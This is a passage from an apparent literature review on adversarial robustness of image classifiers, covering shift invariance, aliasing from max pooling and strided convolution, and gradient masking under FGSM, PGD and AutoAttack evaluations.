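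Suppose the training set consists of an image $x$ and its negative $-x$, as with the two dots. The score of a new image $z$ is then proportional to its similarity to $x$ minus its similarity to $-x$. For a two-layer fully connected network, in which every hidden unit takes the whole image as input, the non-linear parts of the two similarities cancel, leaving $2\,z\cdot x$. The network therefore behaves like the linear classifier that can use the dot's position.

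A two-layer convolutional network with global average pooling compares every patch of $z$ with every patch of $x$ and averages the results. With $q$ pixels in a patch, the difference is

$$K(z,x)-K(z,-x)=\frac{2q}{d^2}\Big(\sum_i z_i\Big)\Big(\sum_j x_j\Big).$$

Only the total brightness of $z$ affects its class, so the margin again shrinks to $2/\sqrt d$. Ordinary trained networks behaved as predicted on the dots. Attacking the fully connected network required a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of nearly 1, while attacking the convolutional network required one of about $1/\sqrt d$.

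The proof depends on the two training images being exact opposites, since otherwise the non-linear parts might not cancel. It also depends on global average pooling, which makes the final step a plain sum over patches. The proof therefore doesn't show that an invariant network with max pooling would have the same weakness.

### Experiments on digits

Singla and colleagues compared fully connected networks with exactly shift-invariant convolutional networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images. Clean accuracy was similar, but the fully connected networks were more robust under PGD, especially at large perturbation budgets, even though their consistency under shifts was only 16–21% on the measure Zhang used.

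They then varied the degree of invariance within one design. Each network had a single convolutional layer with 1,000 filters of 28×28 pixels, the size of an MNIST image. Without padding, a filter fits in only one position, so the network is a fully connected one with 1,000 hidden units. Circular padding repeats the image beyond its edges, so the filter can take more positions.

| Padding | 0 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 | 24 | 28 |
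|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency (%) | 18.1 | 18.1 | 15.1 | 21.7 | 29.8 | 38.4 | 71.5 | 97.8 |

The more consistent networks were less robust to PGD under both ℓ2 and ℓ∞ budgets. This is the best evidence in the paper, because the number and size of the filters stay fixed. But padding also changes how much the network averages. Each filter produces one value without padding and roughly 800 with the most padding, and global average pooling averages them all, so a strong match at one position counts for about 1/800 of the pooled value. The lower robustness could come from invariance, from this dilution, or from both. Repeating the experiment with global max pooling would help separate the two, since padding would give the same invariance without averaging.

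### Comparisons between large networks

The evidence from larger networks is broader but harder to interpret. On SVHN, a dataset of house-number photos, ResNets had much higher clean accuracy than fully connected networks but lower accuracy under strong attacks. On CIFAR-10, five ResNets had a consistency above 75%, compared with 34.8% for AlexNet and 29.2% for a sparse fully connected network. The two less consistent networks had lower clean accuracy, but their accuracy fell more slowly as the attack budget grew.

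On ImageNet, AlexNet again had the lowest consistency and the highest robustness of the convolutional networks. Two vision transformers also fit the pattern, with a consistency of 83.5% and 78.1%. They withstood PGD better than two ResNets with 87.2% and 88.3%.

These networks differ in depth, width, connections and accuracy as well as invariance. AlexNet has eight layers with weights and classifies 56.6% of ImageNet images correctly, while ResNet-50 has 50 and classifies 76.2% correctly. Singla and colleagues ruled out one other explanation, batch normalisation, a step that rescales a layer's outputs during training, because VGG networks without it are also more consistent and less robust than AlexNet. For the transformers, attention and the division of images into patches could matter as much as consistency, which is only about 4 to 10 points lower than in the ResNets.

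Another limitation is that Singla and colleagues used ten steps of PGD from a single random start, and a stronger attack might not affect all architectures equally. AlexNet has three max pooling layers and ResNet-50 has one, so the comparison gives no reason to think max pooling caused the ResNets' weakness.

### When the invariant network is more robust

Singla and colleagues tested when shift invariance lowers robustness using two artificial datasets of signals, each 2,000 numbers long. In the first dataset, each class contains $n$ random signals that are orthogonal to one another. In the second, one class contains sine and cosine waves with an odd number of cycles, and the other contains waves with an even number. The figures are the average ℓ2 distance to an adversarial example, so higher means more robust.

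| Data | Network | $n=50$ | $n=100$ | $n=200$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random signals | Fully connected | 0.113 | 0.083 | 0.060 |
| Random signals | Shift-invariant | 0.033 | 0.029 | 0.024 |
| Waves | Fully connected | 0.129 | 0.126 | 0.103 |
| Waves | Shift-invariant | 0.272 | 0.251 | 0.326 |

The invariant network is two to three times easier to fool on the random signals but two to three times harder to fool on the waves.

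The shifted copies of one random signal spread over all 2,000 dimensions, so a class that includes them comes close to the other classes. But a shifted sine wave is still a weighted sum of a sine and a cosine with the same number of cycles, so including all its shifts adds no new dimensions and the classes stay apart.

The waves also show that we can infer little about trained networks from the linear theorem. Every wave has a mean of zero, so no shift-invariant linear classifier could separate the two classes. The shift-invariant network still separated them, and with a larger margin than the fully connected network, so it must have used something other than mean brightness.

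Singla and colleagues also gave all signals in a class a common component and made it stronger. With $n=200$, this raised the fully connected network's average distance from 0.060 to 0.170, although the number of dimensions did not fall. The margin predicted robustness better than the number of dimensions did. For photographs, robustness may therefore depend on whether shifted copies of one class come close to images of another, which the experiments on large networks did not measure.

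### Invariance learned from rotated and shifted images

In *Can we have it all?*, Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues (2021) kept the architecture fixed and increased invariance through training. They trained VGG16 on CIFAR-10 images with random rotations, shifts or both, and widened the range step by step. The networks' predictions became more stable under these transformations, but PGD attacks changed more of them, and the average distance to the decision boundary fell. The same happened in a version of the network designed to handle rotations. Adversarial training with larger perturbation budgets made predictions less stable under rotations and shifts.

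This is better evidence of a trade-off than a comparison between AlexNet and a ResNet. It is also evidence against pooling as the cause, because the pooling layers stayed the same while robustness fell.

The results for adversarially trained networks are less clear. The table shows the percentage accuracy of VGG16 on CIFAR-10. "Rotated" means random rotations of up to 180° in either direction, and the PGD attack has a budget of 8/255. In the last row, the range of rotations and the attack budget increased in stages during training.

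| Training | Clean | Rotated | PGD | Share of clean accuracy kept under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 80.1 | 33.1 | 44.9 | 56.0 |
| Adversarial, with rotations | 54.6 | 53.7 | 32.8 | 60.1 |
| Adversarial, with rotations, in stages | 65.0 | 61.4 | 36.0 | 55.4 |

Adding rotations lowered robust accuracy by 12 points and clean accuracy by 25, so the network kept a slightly larger share of its clean accuracy under attack than before. The same network may simply have become worse in general because it had to learn a harder task. Training in stages recovered some accuracy on all three measures, so part of the loss came from the training method.

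Kamath and colleagues also prove a trade-off in a simple statistical model. One input value, which the transformation leaves in place, matches the label with probability $p$. Many other values each provide weak evidence about the label, which a small perturbation can cancel. A classifier that uses only the first value is correct with probability $p$ on both transformed and attacked inputs, so the trade-off applies only to accuracy above $p$.

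*Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) proves a similar conflict for a model in which the one strong feature can shift by up to three pixels in each direction, giving it 49 possible positions. A classifier that relies on this feature withstands ℓ∞ perturbations, but an attacker can move the feature to hide it among other features. Ignoring all 49 positions protects the classifier against this movement but leaves it with only weak evidence. Both models show that a conflict is possible, but how often photographs resemble them has to be tested empirically.

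### Networks built to be exactly invariant

Later designs achieve exact invariance while still subsampling. In *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks*, Chaman and Dokmanić (2020) use the feature map itself to choose which values to keep, so the selection shifts with the image. Their networks reach 100% consistency, even before training, without losing accuracy. *Alias-Free Convnets* (Michaeli, Michaeli and Soudry, 2023) extends exact invariance to shifts by a fraction of a pixel.

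Exact shift invariance helps when the attacker can only shift the image. *Alias-Free ViT* (2025) describes an attack that tries all 169 circular shifts of up to six pixels in each direction and succeeds if any of them causes an error. Under this attack, the small invariant transformer lost less than 1% of its original accuracy, while an ordinary one lost 14%. For the smallest versions, the losses were 2% and 25%.

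The protection is narrow, however. *Positional Encoding is All You Need for Scalable Equivariance Constraint Relaxation* (2026) tests a similar transformer with more realistic shifts, in which new content enters at the edge or the software has to interpolate between pixels. The exactly invariant version and versions with a looser constraint performed more alike under these attacks than under circular shifts. Adversarial perturbations of individual pixels differ even more from circular shifts, so robustness to shifts is weak evidence of robustness to such perturbations.

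Exact shift invariance means that a classifier gives an image and its shifted copy the same label. Kamath and colleagues point out that a pixel perturbation that fools such a classifier on the image will also fool it on the copy if the perturbation is shifted too. The worst-case error rate is therefore the same on both sets of images, but it may be high or low.

The same limit applies to the theory in *Bridging Symmetry and Robustness*, where Wang, Uddin and colleagues (2025) argue that built-in symmetry improves robustness. They study equivariant layers, whose feature maps rotate or change scale along with the image. They prove that, under certain conditions, the gradient of the gap between two class scores has the same length for an image and its transformed copies. The network is then equally sensitive to all the copies, but the gradient isn't necessarily short.

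Their experiments contradict a general rule that invariance harms robustness. Without adversarial training, convolutional networks with added rotation- and scale-equivariant layers had higher accuracy under FGSM and PGD on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The best design runs these layers alongside ordinary ones and joins their outputs, so it differs from the baseline in more than symmetry. *Robustness of Rotation-Equivariant Networks to Adversarial Perturbations* (Dumont, Maggio and Montalvo, 2018) had found rotation-equivariant networks less vulnerable to geometric attacks, which are easier for them to resist.

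*Improving Shift Invariance in Convolutional Neural Networks with Translation Invariant Polyphase Sampling* (Saha and Gokhale, 2024) introduces a learned pooling operation. The paper links poor shift invariance to a bias towards sampling the largest values, and reports that the new operation improves both consistency under shifts and adversarial robustness. Greater invariance and greater robustness can therefore occur together. However, the operation also changes which information subsampling keeps, so the gain in robustness may not come from the invariance.

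## The case that subsampling, not the maximum, causes the weakness

Most designs that restore shift invariance change how a network subsamples, and some researchers think subsampling also makes networks easy to attack. Max pooling and strided convolution both subsample, so on this view replacing one with the other helps little. The remedy would be to blur a feature map before subsampling it, as engineers do when they shrink a photograph.

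### Sampling and aliasing

Any row of numbers is a sum of waves of different frequencies, where a wave's frequency is the number of cycles it completes per position. Under the sampling theorem, samples determine a signal uniquely only if every wave in it has a frequency below half the sampling rate, which means each cycle gets more than two samples.

When a network keeps every second value, only waves with cycles longer than four positions meet this condition. Faster waves turn into slower ones, an effect called aliasing.

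| Wave | Values | Every second value |
|---|---|---|
| One cycle in eight positions | 1, 0.71, 0, −0.71, −1, −0.71, 0, 0.71 | 1, 0, −1, 0 |
| Three cycles in eight positions | 1, −0.71, 0, 0.71, −1, 0.71, 0, −0.71 | 1, 0, −1, 0 |

After subsampling, the two waves are indistinguishable in the row. Zhang mentions the example of a wheel that seems to spin backwards in films because the camera takes too few frames per second.

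Ribeiro and Schön (2021), in *How Convolutional Neural Networks Deal with Aliasing*, give the rule for feature maps. If $X$ holds the strengths and phases of the waves in a map, and a network keeps every second value in each direction, then each wave in the smaller map is

$$X'=\tfrac14\big(X_{\text{coarse}}+X_{\text{fine},1}+X_{\text{fine},2}+X_{\text{fine},3}\big).$$

One of the four terms comes from the coarse wave that should be there, and the other three come from finer waves. Blurring the map before subsampling shrinks those three.

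This lets an attacker hide a coarse change in a fine pattern. Natural images consist mainly of slow and medium waves, and people hardly notice a faint, very fine pattern. Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba (2022), in *Aliasing is a Driver of Adversarial Attacks*, demonstrate this with a system that computes horizontal brightness differences with a stride of 2. Their attack manipulates the pixels that the stride keeps and uses the discarded ones to make the pattern less noticeable. With a budget of 16/255, the photograph looks the same but the output changes completely. Other attacks have exploited the software that shrinks images before they reach a classifier, and these work whatever the classifier's architecture.

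### A fine pattern in a flat row

Suppose every value in a row is 0.50, and an attacker alternately adds and subtracts 0.03. The row becomes 0.53, 0.47, 0.53, 0.47 and so on. The table shows the value each operation outputs at every position, ignoring the ends of the row.

| Operation | Output |
|---|---|
| Keep every second value | 0.53 |
| Maximum of each pair | 0.53 |
| Mean of each pair | 0.50 |
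| Blur, then keep every second value | 0.50 |
| Stride-1 maximum, blur, then keep every second value | 0.53 |
| Blur, stride-1 maximum, then keep every second value | 0.50 |

The blur replaces each value with a weighted average of itself and its two neighbours, with weights (1, 2, 1)/4. A high value of 0.53 becomes (0.47 + 2 × 0.53 + 0.47)/4 = 0.50, and a low value of 0.47 also becomes 0.50.

Plain subsampling passes on the perturbation because it happens to keep the high values. If it started one position later, it would output 0.47, whereas max pooling outputs 0.53 either way. Taking the maximum of neighbouring pairs at stride 1 already turns the whole row into 0.53, leaving no fine pattern for a later blur to remove or for subsampling to alias. In this example, the maximum alone causes the error in max pooling.

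This pattern helps the attacker hide the perturbation but doesn't make the attack stronger. Adding 0.03 to every value would use the same ℓ∞ and ℓ2 budgets and raise every output in the table to 0.53, including those of the mean and the blur. Neither budget accounts for how visible a pattern is.

### How a stride can strengthen an attack

A filter before the subsampling can also strengthen the attacker. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024) gives an example with a 16×16 image of ones and a 2×2 filter with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1). At stride 2 the windows don't overlap, so each pixel is multiplied by only one of the four weights. The gradient of the summed outputs therefore forms a fine, regular pattern, with −1 at one pixel in four and 1 at the other three.

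An FGSM step based on this gradient adds ε to three pixels in each window and subtracts ε from the fourth, which raises every output by 4ε. At stride 1, each pixel away from the edges is multiplied by each of the four weights once, so its gradient is 1 + 1 + 1 − 1 = 2. The best attack on the summed outputs then brightens all pixels by ε and raises each output by 2ε. The larger stride therefore doubles how far an attacker can move all the outputs together. Blurring the stride-1 outputs with (1, 2, 1)/4 in each direction before subsampling brings this limit back to 2ε.

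This supports the aliasing account more strongly than the flat row does, and it involves no maximum. It also shows how an attack can exploit aliasing without being designed to, since the gradient already contains the fine pattern. But the advantage depends on the weights having mixed signs. With four weights of 1, the limit is 4ε at either stride. *Aliasing in Convnets* (2025) gives a more general theory for one-dimensional filters, relating aliasing in strided convolutions to their numerical stability.

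Max pooling also puts fine patterns into the gradient. *Saliency Strikes Back* (Muzellec, Fel and colleagues, 2023) followed the gradient backwards through a ResNet-50 and found that the gradient's share of fine detail jumped at each max pooling operation. The same happened in an untrained network, so training wasn't the cause. Replacing max pooling with average pooling clearly reduced the effect, and VGG16 gave similar results.

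The stride was the same in both kinds of pooling, so this result points to the maximum, which passes the gradient back to only one position in each window. However, Muzellec and colleagues wanted to improve methods that explain a classifier's decisions and didn't measure adversarial robustness. A fine pattern in the gradient shows which way an attack will step, but not how well the attack will work.

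### Two sources of distortion in max pooling

Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba identify subsampling, ReLU and max pooling as causes of aliasing in convolutional networks. A stride-1 convolution doesn't cause aliasing, because it can strengthen or weaken the waves in its input but can't create new ones. Max pooling can cause aliasing through its stride and through the maximum, which is non-linear and can create new waves.

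The standard way to reduce aliasing from the stride is to blur just before subsampling. For a stride of $K$, the blur should remove frequencies above $1/(2K)$ cycles per position, which is one cycle in four positions when $K=2$. In Zhang's example, shifting the input row by one position changes the max-pooled output from 0, 1, 0, 1 to all ones. With a (1, 2, 1)/4 blur between the maximum and the subsampling, the output is 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 before the shift and all 0.75 after it, so the values change by at most 0.25 instead of 1.

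The maximum is harder to treat. A polynomial of degree $d$ raises the highest frequency in a signal by at most a factor of $d$, so a designer can enlarge the feature map beforehand so that it can represent the new frequencies. This works reasonably well for ReLU, which a fourth-degree polynomial approximates with a mean squared error below 1% for normally distributed inputs. No polynomial of such a low degree approximates max pooling well.

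Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba therefore use a heuristic argument. They treat max pooling as irregular sampling, which picks one representative from each $K\times K$ neighbourhood. On average it takes one sample every $K$ positions in each direction, so they apply the blur that regular sampling at that rate would need. This leads to a blur on each side of the maximum:

$$\text{feature map}\;\to\;\text{blur}\;\to\;\text{stride-1 maximum}\;\to\;\text{blur}\;\to\;\text{subsampling}.$$

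In the flat row, the blur before the maximum removes the perturbation, which the blur after it can't do. But no blur can prevent all the distortion the maximum causes. The slow wave from the earlier table completes one cycle in eight positions and has a mean of zero. It satisfies the sampling theorem at stride 2, so even a perfect blur would leave it unchanged. The maxima of its four pairs are 1, 0, −0.71 and 0.71, with a mean of 0.25, so the maximum shifts the signal upward even without any aliasing from the stride.

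The analysis thus supports attributing part of the distortion to the stride, but it doesn't rule out the maximum as another cause. Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba's experiments can't separate the two effects either. Their modified networks withstood weak attacks better, but the researchers had also changed every ReLU in the layers they treated, partly by shifting each channel so that at least 60% of its values stayed positive. They conclude that aliasing plays a significant role in adversarial vulnerability but is not the whole explanation.

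### Less aliasing after adversarial training

Grabinski, Keuper and Keuper (2022) reported in *Aliasing coincides with CNNs vulnerability towards adversarial attacks* that adversarially trained networks have less aliasing than ordinary ones. Their journal paper, *Aliasing and adversarial robust generalization of CNNs* (2022), gives the full method and more experiments.

Their measure compares two versions of each subsampled feature map. One comes from the network's strided convolution. For the other, they run the same convolution at stride 1, remove every wave too fast for the smaller map, and only then reduce the size. If $F_{\text{stride},k}$ and $F_{\text{free},k}$ are the Fourier transforms of the two versions of map $k$, which list the strengths and phases of their waves, the measure over $K$ maps is

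$$AM=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big\|F_{\text{free},k}-F_{\text{stride},k}\big\|_1 .$$

The aliasing measure is zero when there is no aliasing. For the alternating row, plain subsampling gives 0.53 and the alias-free version gives 0.50, so the measure is 0.03.

They applied it to CIFAR-10 networks with two ResNet designs. In the larger one, the correlations between aliasing at four strided convolutions and robust accuracy under AutoAttack were −0.87, −0.97, −0.77 and −0.91. In the smaller design, most adversarially trained networks also had less aliasing than the ordinary network in the earlier layers, but didn't differ significantly from it in the deepest layers.

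These correlations are weaker evidence than they look. The comparison includes two ordinary networks with high aliasing and zero robust accuracy, and adversarially trained networks with less aliasing and higher robust accuracy. The gap between these groups can produce a strong correlation even if aliasing does little to predict which adversarially trained network is more robust. The two ordinary networks also differ in aliasing, although both have zero robust accuracy.

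For the smaller design, the table gives accuracies in per cent and the aliasing in the network's second stage.

| Training | Clean | PGD | Aliasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.29 | 0.00 | 12.12 |
| FGSM | 90.85 | 7.05 | 9.31 |
| FGSM, stopped early by a PGD test | 80.16 | 39.76 | 6.14 |
| FGSM, stopped early by the aliasing measure | 82.91 | 52.43 | 5.78 |
| "Free" adversarial training, a cheaper method | 83.86 | 48.10 | 5.62 |
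| PGD | 85.06 | 56.37 | 6.30 |
| Method of Rice and colleagues | 84.58 | 46.70 | 3.99 |

The two networks with little or no robustness have the most aliasing. Among the other five, networks with less aliasing are not consistently more robust. The most robust network, trained with PGD, has the most aliasing of the five, and the network with the least aliasing comes fourth in robust accuracy.

The measure also depends on scale. Halving every value in a feature map would halve its aliasing measure, although the same share of the signal would be aliased. Some of the difference between ordinary and adversarially trained networks could therefore come from feature maps that have smaller values or are smoother, rather than from better sampling.

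The best evidence in the journal paper comes from tracking individual networks during FGSM training. Aliasing rose sharply when PGD accuracy collapsed to zero. This happened after 60 to 70 passes through the training data in the larger network and about 180 in the smaller one. Grabinski and colleagues therefore stopped training when aliasing exceeded its recent median by 33%. In all five test runs, a threshold between 30% and 35% gave the same stopping point as a direct PGD test.

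Aliasing is therefore a useful warning sign of catastrophic overfitting. But at the same moment, the networks also became much more confident on both clean and attacked images, including in their wrong answers, and the perturbations that fooled them moved towards finer detail. Aliasing could be the cause of the collapse or another symptom of it.

All these measurements concern strided convolutions. A later paper by the same researchers, *Fix your downsampling ASAP!* (Grabinski, Keuper and Keuper, 2023), applied the measure to pooling methods, using 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. Max pooling averaged 0.26 and plain subsampling 0.17, which is consistent with the maximum adding distortion of its own. The scores varied widely between images, with standard deviations of 0.30 and 0.17, and they were measured on pooled photographs, not on the feature maps inside a trained network.

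### How much aliasing an attack adds

Ribeiro and Schön asked whether attacks increase aliasing within a single network, a ResNet-34 trained on ImageNet. They examined seven points where the network subsamples, including its max pooling layer. At that layer, they measured only the subsampling that follows the stride-1 maximum.

For each wave in a subsampled map, they checked which of the four terms in the formula above contributed significantly, using a threshold of one tenth of the largest wave in the map. They counted a wave as aliased if any of the three finer terms contributed significantly. Roughly half the waves were aliased, and in most of those cases several terms had mixed. The network's convolutions could in principle have blurred its maps enough to prevent aliasing, but the network had not learned to do this.

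Aliasing was almost equally common in images the network classified correctly and those it misclassified. When Ribeiro and Schön attacked the network with 100 steps of PGD, accuracy fell as the perturbation budget grew, but the aliased share rose only slightly. They concluded that aliasing did not seem to be the main weakness the attack exploited.

The measurement doesn't quite support that conclusion, because counting aliased waves doesn't measure how strong the aliased parts are or how much they affect the decision. Half the waves are already aliased, so an attack could exploit those without adding to the count. The result is still evidence against the simpler idea that attacks work by causing aliasing where there was none.

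Ribeiro and Schön also tested whether aliasing prevents a network from telling fine patterns from coarse ones. They trained a ResNet-20 to sort noisy 32×32 wave patterns into 400 frequencies. It reached 99.2% accuracy, although more than half the waves in its subsampled feature maps were aliased. Adding channels improved performance on harder versions of the task, but adding layers didn't. They argue that the channels mix fine and coarse waves in different ways, so later layers can combine several channels to recover information that a single channel has lost.

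The wave experiment shows that a network can reliably distinguish fine details from coarse structure despite heavy aliasing, at least when the noise is random and the task rewards making the distinction. This undercuts Grabinski, Keuper and Keuper's assumption that a network with aliasing can't do so reliably, which is why they expect it to be easy to attack.

### Where perturbations lie in the spectrum

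If attacks exploit aliasing, their perturbations should contain a lot of fine detail, but whether they do depends on the images. *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* (Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2021) measured which frequencies in a perturbation most influenced a classifier's output. For ordinary CIFAR-10 networks these were high frequencies, and adversarial training shifted them towards low ones. For ImageNet and TinyImageNet (a smaller version with 64×64 images), they were low to medium even before adversarial training. Other architectures, image sizes and ℓ2 attacks gave similar results, so Maiya and colleagues attribute the difference to the datasets.

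*Towards a Novel Perspective on Adversarial Examples Driven by Frequency* (2024) found that, across three datasets, four networks and two attacks, perturbations mostly affected the upper part of the low-frequency range. *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations* (2019) found that leading ImageNet defences were about as vulnerable to low-frequency perturbations as undefended networks. Those defences seem to have relied on perturbations being fine-grained.

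These findings weaken the idea that adversarial perturbations are essentially fine noise more than they weaken the aliasing explanation. A network that halves its maps five times can alias even coarse patterns. A wave with a ten-pixel cycle has five values per cycle after the first halving and 2.5 after the second, which is still enough to represent it. After the third it has only 1.25, so it aliases if the layers in between have passed it on. Measuring a perturbation's frequencies at the input therefore isn't enough to establish whether it aliases deeper in the network.

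Fine-grained perturbations don't prove that subsampling causes the weakness either. *Local Convolutions Cause an Implicit Bias towards High Frequency Adversarial Examples* (2020) traces them to the small size of convolutional filters. A filter that covers only a few pixels responds to a wide range of frequencies, so training tends to give it some sensitivity to fine detail. Vision transformers, which compare distant parts of an image, had much less of this bias but were no less vulnerable to attacks overall.

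### Correlation and cause

Adversarial training could reduce aliasing as a side effect. A network that learns to ignore fine detail will have smoother feature maps, and smooth maps alias less under the same stride. In *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023), Huang, Lin and colleagues provide evidence that adversarial training teaches networks to ignore fine detail. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 in three ways and tested it on both full images and images with the fine detail removed by keeping only the lowest half of the frequencies in each direction. The figures are accuracies in per cent.

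| Training | Full images | Without fine detail | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.43 | 46.71 | 0.0 |
| Ordinary, on images without fine detail | 92.03 | 91.45 | 0.05 |
| Adversarial | 81.98 | 78.63 | 51.69 |

Removing fine detail halves the ordinary network's accuracy but lowers the adversarially trained network's by only about three points. The network in the middle row also relies on coarse structure, but PGD still fools it almost every time because the attack concentrates its perturbations in the coarse frequencies that the network uses. Huang and colleagues found the same on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet.

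Ignoring fine detail is therefore not enough to make a classifier robust. The experiment doesn't directly test aliasing, because ReLU and max pooling can create fine patterns inside the network even when the input image is coarse.

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026) show in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* how misleading correlations of this kind can be. They studied networks trained to match brain scans of people looking at pictures, which makes the networks somewhat more robust. The more robust a network was, the larger the share of its perturbations that fell in a middle band of frequencies important for human object recognition (rank correlation 0.98).

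Shao and colleagues then made networks rely on that band directly, by scrambling the other frequencies in 30% or 50% of the training images. Robustness fell, and fell further at 50%. Making networks rely on low frequencies raised robustness a little, but much less than matching brain scans did, even though it changed the networks' use of frequencies far more.

Their study examines the frequencies a network uses, not aliasing, so it can't show that aliasing is harmless. But it does show that a near-perfect correlation with robustness can reverse when researchers intervene. Grabinski and colleagues themselves hypothesise in *FrequencyLowCut Pooling* that removing aliasing won't make a network robust without adversarial training.

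## Whether max pooling resists attacks or only hides the gradient

Most of the robustness figures for max pooling come from attacks that follow the gradient. Such an attack may fail because no adversarial perturbation exists within the size limit, or because the gradient points in a poor direction. Max pooling could well cause the second kind of failure, because it passes no gradient back to most of its inputs.

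### What a single gradient step misses

An attacker computes the gradient backwards, from the loss to the image, and multiplies by each layer's derivatives along the way. For a window with values $z_1,\dots,z_k$, the derivatives of the two pooling operations are

$$\frac{\partial \max}{\partial z_i}=\begin{cases}1&\text{if }z_i\text{ is the largest}\\0&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{\partial\,\text{mean}}{\partial z_i}=\frac1k .$$

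Max pooling sends the whole gradient to the largest value and none to the others. The zeros are correct for tiny changes, since a value below the maximum has no effect on the output. But the gradient is the same whether the second-largest value is far below the largest or almost equal to it, so it doesn't indicate how much change it would take for another value to become the largest.

Suppose a window holds 0.50, 0.48, 0.20 and 0.10, and an attacker who can change each value by up to 0.1 wants to lower the output. FGSM changes only the 0.50, because the other three gradients are zero. That value drops to 0.40, the 0.48 becomes the maximum, and the output falls by only 0.02. PGD with steps of 0.03 recomputes the gradient each time, so it always lowers whichever value is largest. After seven steps the output reaches 0.40, the lowest value possible within the 0.1 limit.

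If the gap between the top two values is $g$, a single FGSM step lowers the maximum by $g$ or ε, whichever is smaller, while the best attack always lowers it by ε. FGSM therefore underestimates the attacker most in flat windows, where $g$ is small and max pooling also offers the least real protection. A single step is already the best attack for raising the maximum, and for average pooling it is the best attack in both directions because the mean is linear.

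In a real network, the attacker changes pixels, and a single step can backfire because neighbouring features share pixels. For example, if three pixels in a row have values 0.99, 0.49 and 0.01, and a filter subtracts from each pixel its right-hand neighbour, the two features are 0.50 and 0.48. A step that lowers the first feature raises the middle pixel, which also raises the second feature.

| Attack on the maximum, with ε = 0.1 | Pixels | Features | Maximum |
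|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99, 0.49, 0.01 | 0.50, 0.48 | 0.50 |
| One step of 0.1 | 0.89, 0.59, 0.01 | 0.30, 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Ten steps of 0.02 | 0.89, 0.49, 0.11 | 0.40, 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Best possible | 0.89, 0.50, 0.11 | 0.39, 0.39 | 0.39 |

The single step raises the output the attacker wanted to lower, while ten small steps come within 0.01 of the best attack. With average pooling, one step would lower the mean from 0.49 to 0.39, the best possible result for the attacker. A comparison based on FGSM can therefore make max pooling look more robust even if the two networks are equally robust.

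### The warning signs of gradient masking

A network masks its gradient if it "does not have useful gradients" for an attacker. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) adopts this definition from earlier work and examines nine defences from a leading 2018 conference. Seven relied on masking, and new attacks broke six of those completely and the other partially. Some defences had operations without a usable derivative, some were random, and some involved computations so long that the gradient vanished or exploded. A network can also mask its gradient by accident, if every operation is differentiable but following the gradient doesn't raise the loss over longer distances. Max pooling could cause this accidental kind of masking.

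Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs. The table applies them to the experiments by Matoba and colleagues, which used only FGSM and found max pooling more robust.

| Warning sign | In the FGSM experiments |
|---|---|
| A one-step attack succeeds more often than a many-step attack | Unknown, no many-step attack |
| An attack without access to the network's gradients succeeds more often than one with access | Unknown, no such attack |
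| Random sampling finds adversarial perturbations that gradient attacks miss | Unknown, no random sampling |
| An attack with an unlimited budget fails on some images | Present |
| A larger budget doesn't make the attack more successful | Present at the largest budgets |

With an unlimited budget, an attacker can turn any image into one of another class, so accuracy should fall to zero. On MNIST, where pixels normally range from 0 to 1, accuracy at the largest budget of 10 was still 8.2% with max pooling and 7.0% without it. Each figure was the same at a budget of 7.5, which suggests that the software clips pixel values, so a larger step no longer changes anything. On CIFAR-10, all four versions of the ResNet ended just below 10%, the accuracy of random guessing. A single huge step seems to scramble the image without steering it towards a wrong class.

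Both signs also appear in the networks without max pooling, so they are evidence that the attack was weak, not that max pooling in particular masks the gradient. The size of max pooling's advantage remains uncertain, because a weak attack may overestimate the robustness of some networks more than others.

The FGSM test by Matoba and colleagues could have missed much of their network's vulnerability. Their max-pooled network scored 99.1% at a nominal budget of 0.3. The ordinary digit classifier that Rauter and colleagues attacked also has two max pooling layers, and its accuracy fell to zero under PGD with a budget of 0.3. Some of this difference probably arises because the scale of Matoba and colleagues' budgets is unclear, but max pooling doesn't protect a digit classifier against a strong attack such as PGD at 0.3.

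### The attacks needed to detect masking

The minimum test is PGD with several random starts. A random start changes which value is largest in nearly tied windows, so each attempt sends the gradient to different positions. A gradient-free attack doesn't depend on where the gradient goes. AutoAttack includes both kinds of attack. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) lists its four parts as two versions of PGD with different losses, FAB, and the gradient-free Square Attack.

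The attacker can also replace the derivative of the maximum. Athalye and colleagues describe a method called backward pass differentiable approximation, in which the attacker computes the network's output as usual but uses a smoother function to calculate the gradient. They developed it for operations without a usable derivative, but note that it can also give a more useful gradient for a network that is already differentiable. When they used the smooth function to compute the output as well, the attack was much less effective or failed completely.

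Direct comparisons of max pooling with other operations mostly lack these tests. *Pool Me Wisely* used only FGSM to attack its transformers. It suggests that max pooling can amplify a perturbation or ignore it, depending on whether it falls in the selected region. This explanation fits random noise better than an attack, because an attacker with the gradient knows which positions the network selected. Xu and colleagues used PGD but didn't run AutoAttack on their networks with max pooling.

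Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues' AutoAttack results are the best evidence that gradient masking doesn't fully explain max pooling's advantage. At a budget of 2/255, the advantage under AutoAttack was about 86% as large as under PGD on both of their networks. Accuracy fell to zero at 8/255, as it should when an attack works properly on an undefended network.

L2 pooling did almost as well as max pooling in the same tests, although it sends some of the gradient to every non-zero value in the window. If zeros in the gradient had caused the measured robustness, L2 pooling should have done much worse.

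Weaker attacks can still rank models correctly. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) compared the conclusions from FGSM and PGD with those from AutoAttack across different architectures and training methods. The conclusions agreed for nearly all configurations, and the two exceptions were not statistically significant. But the comparison covered broad design choices, not pooling layers, whose effects are often only a few points. *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) uses AutoAttack to study architecture because stronger attacks have exposed so many inflated results.

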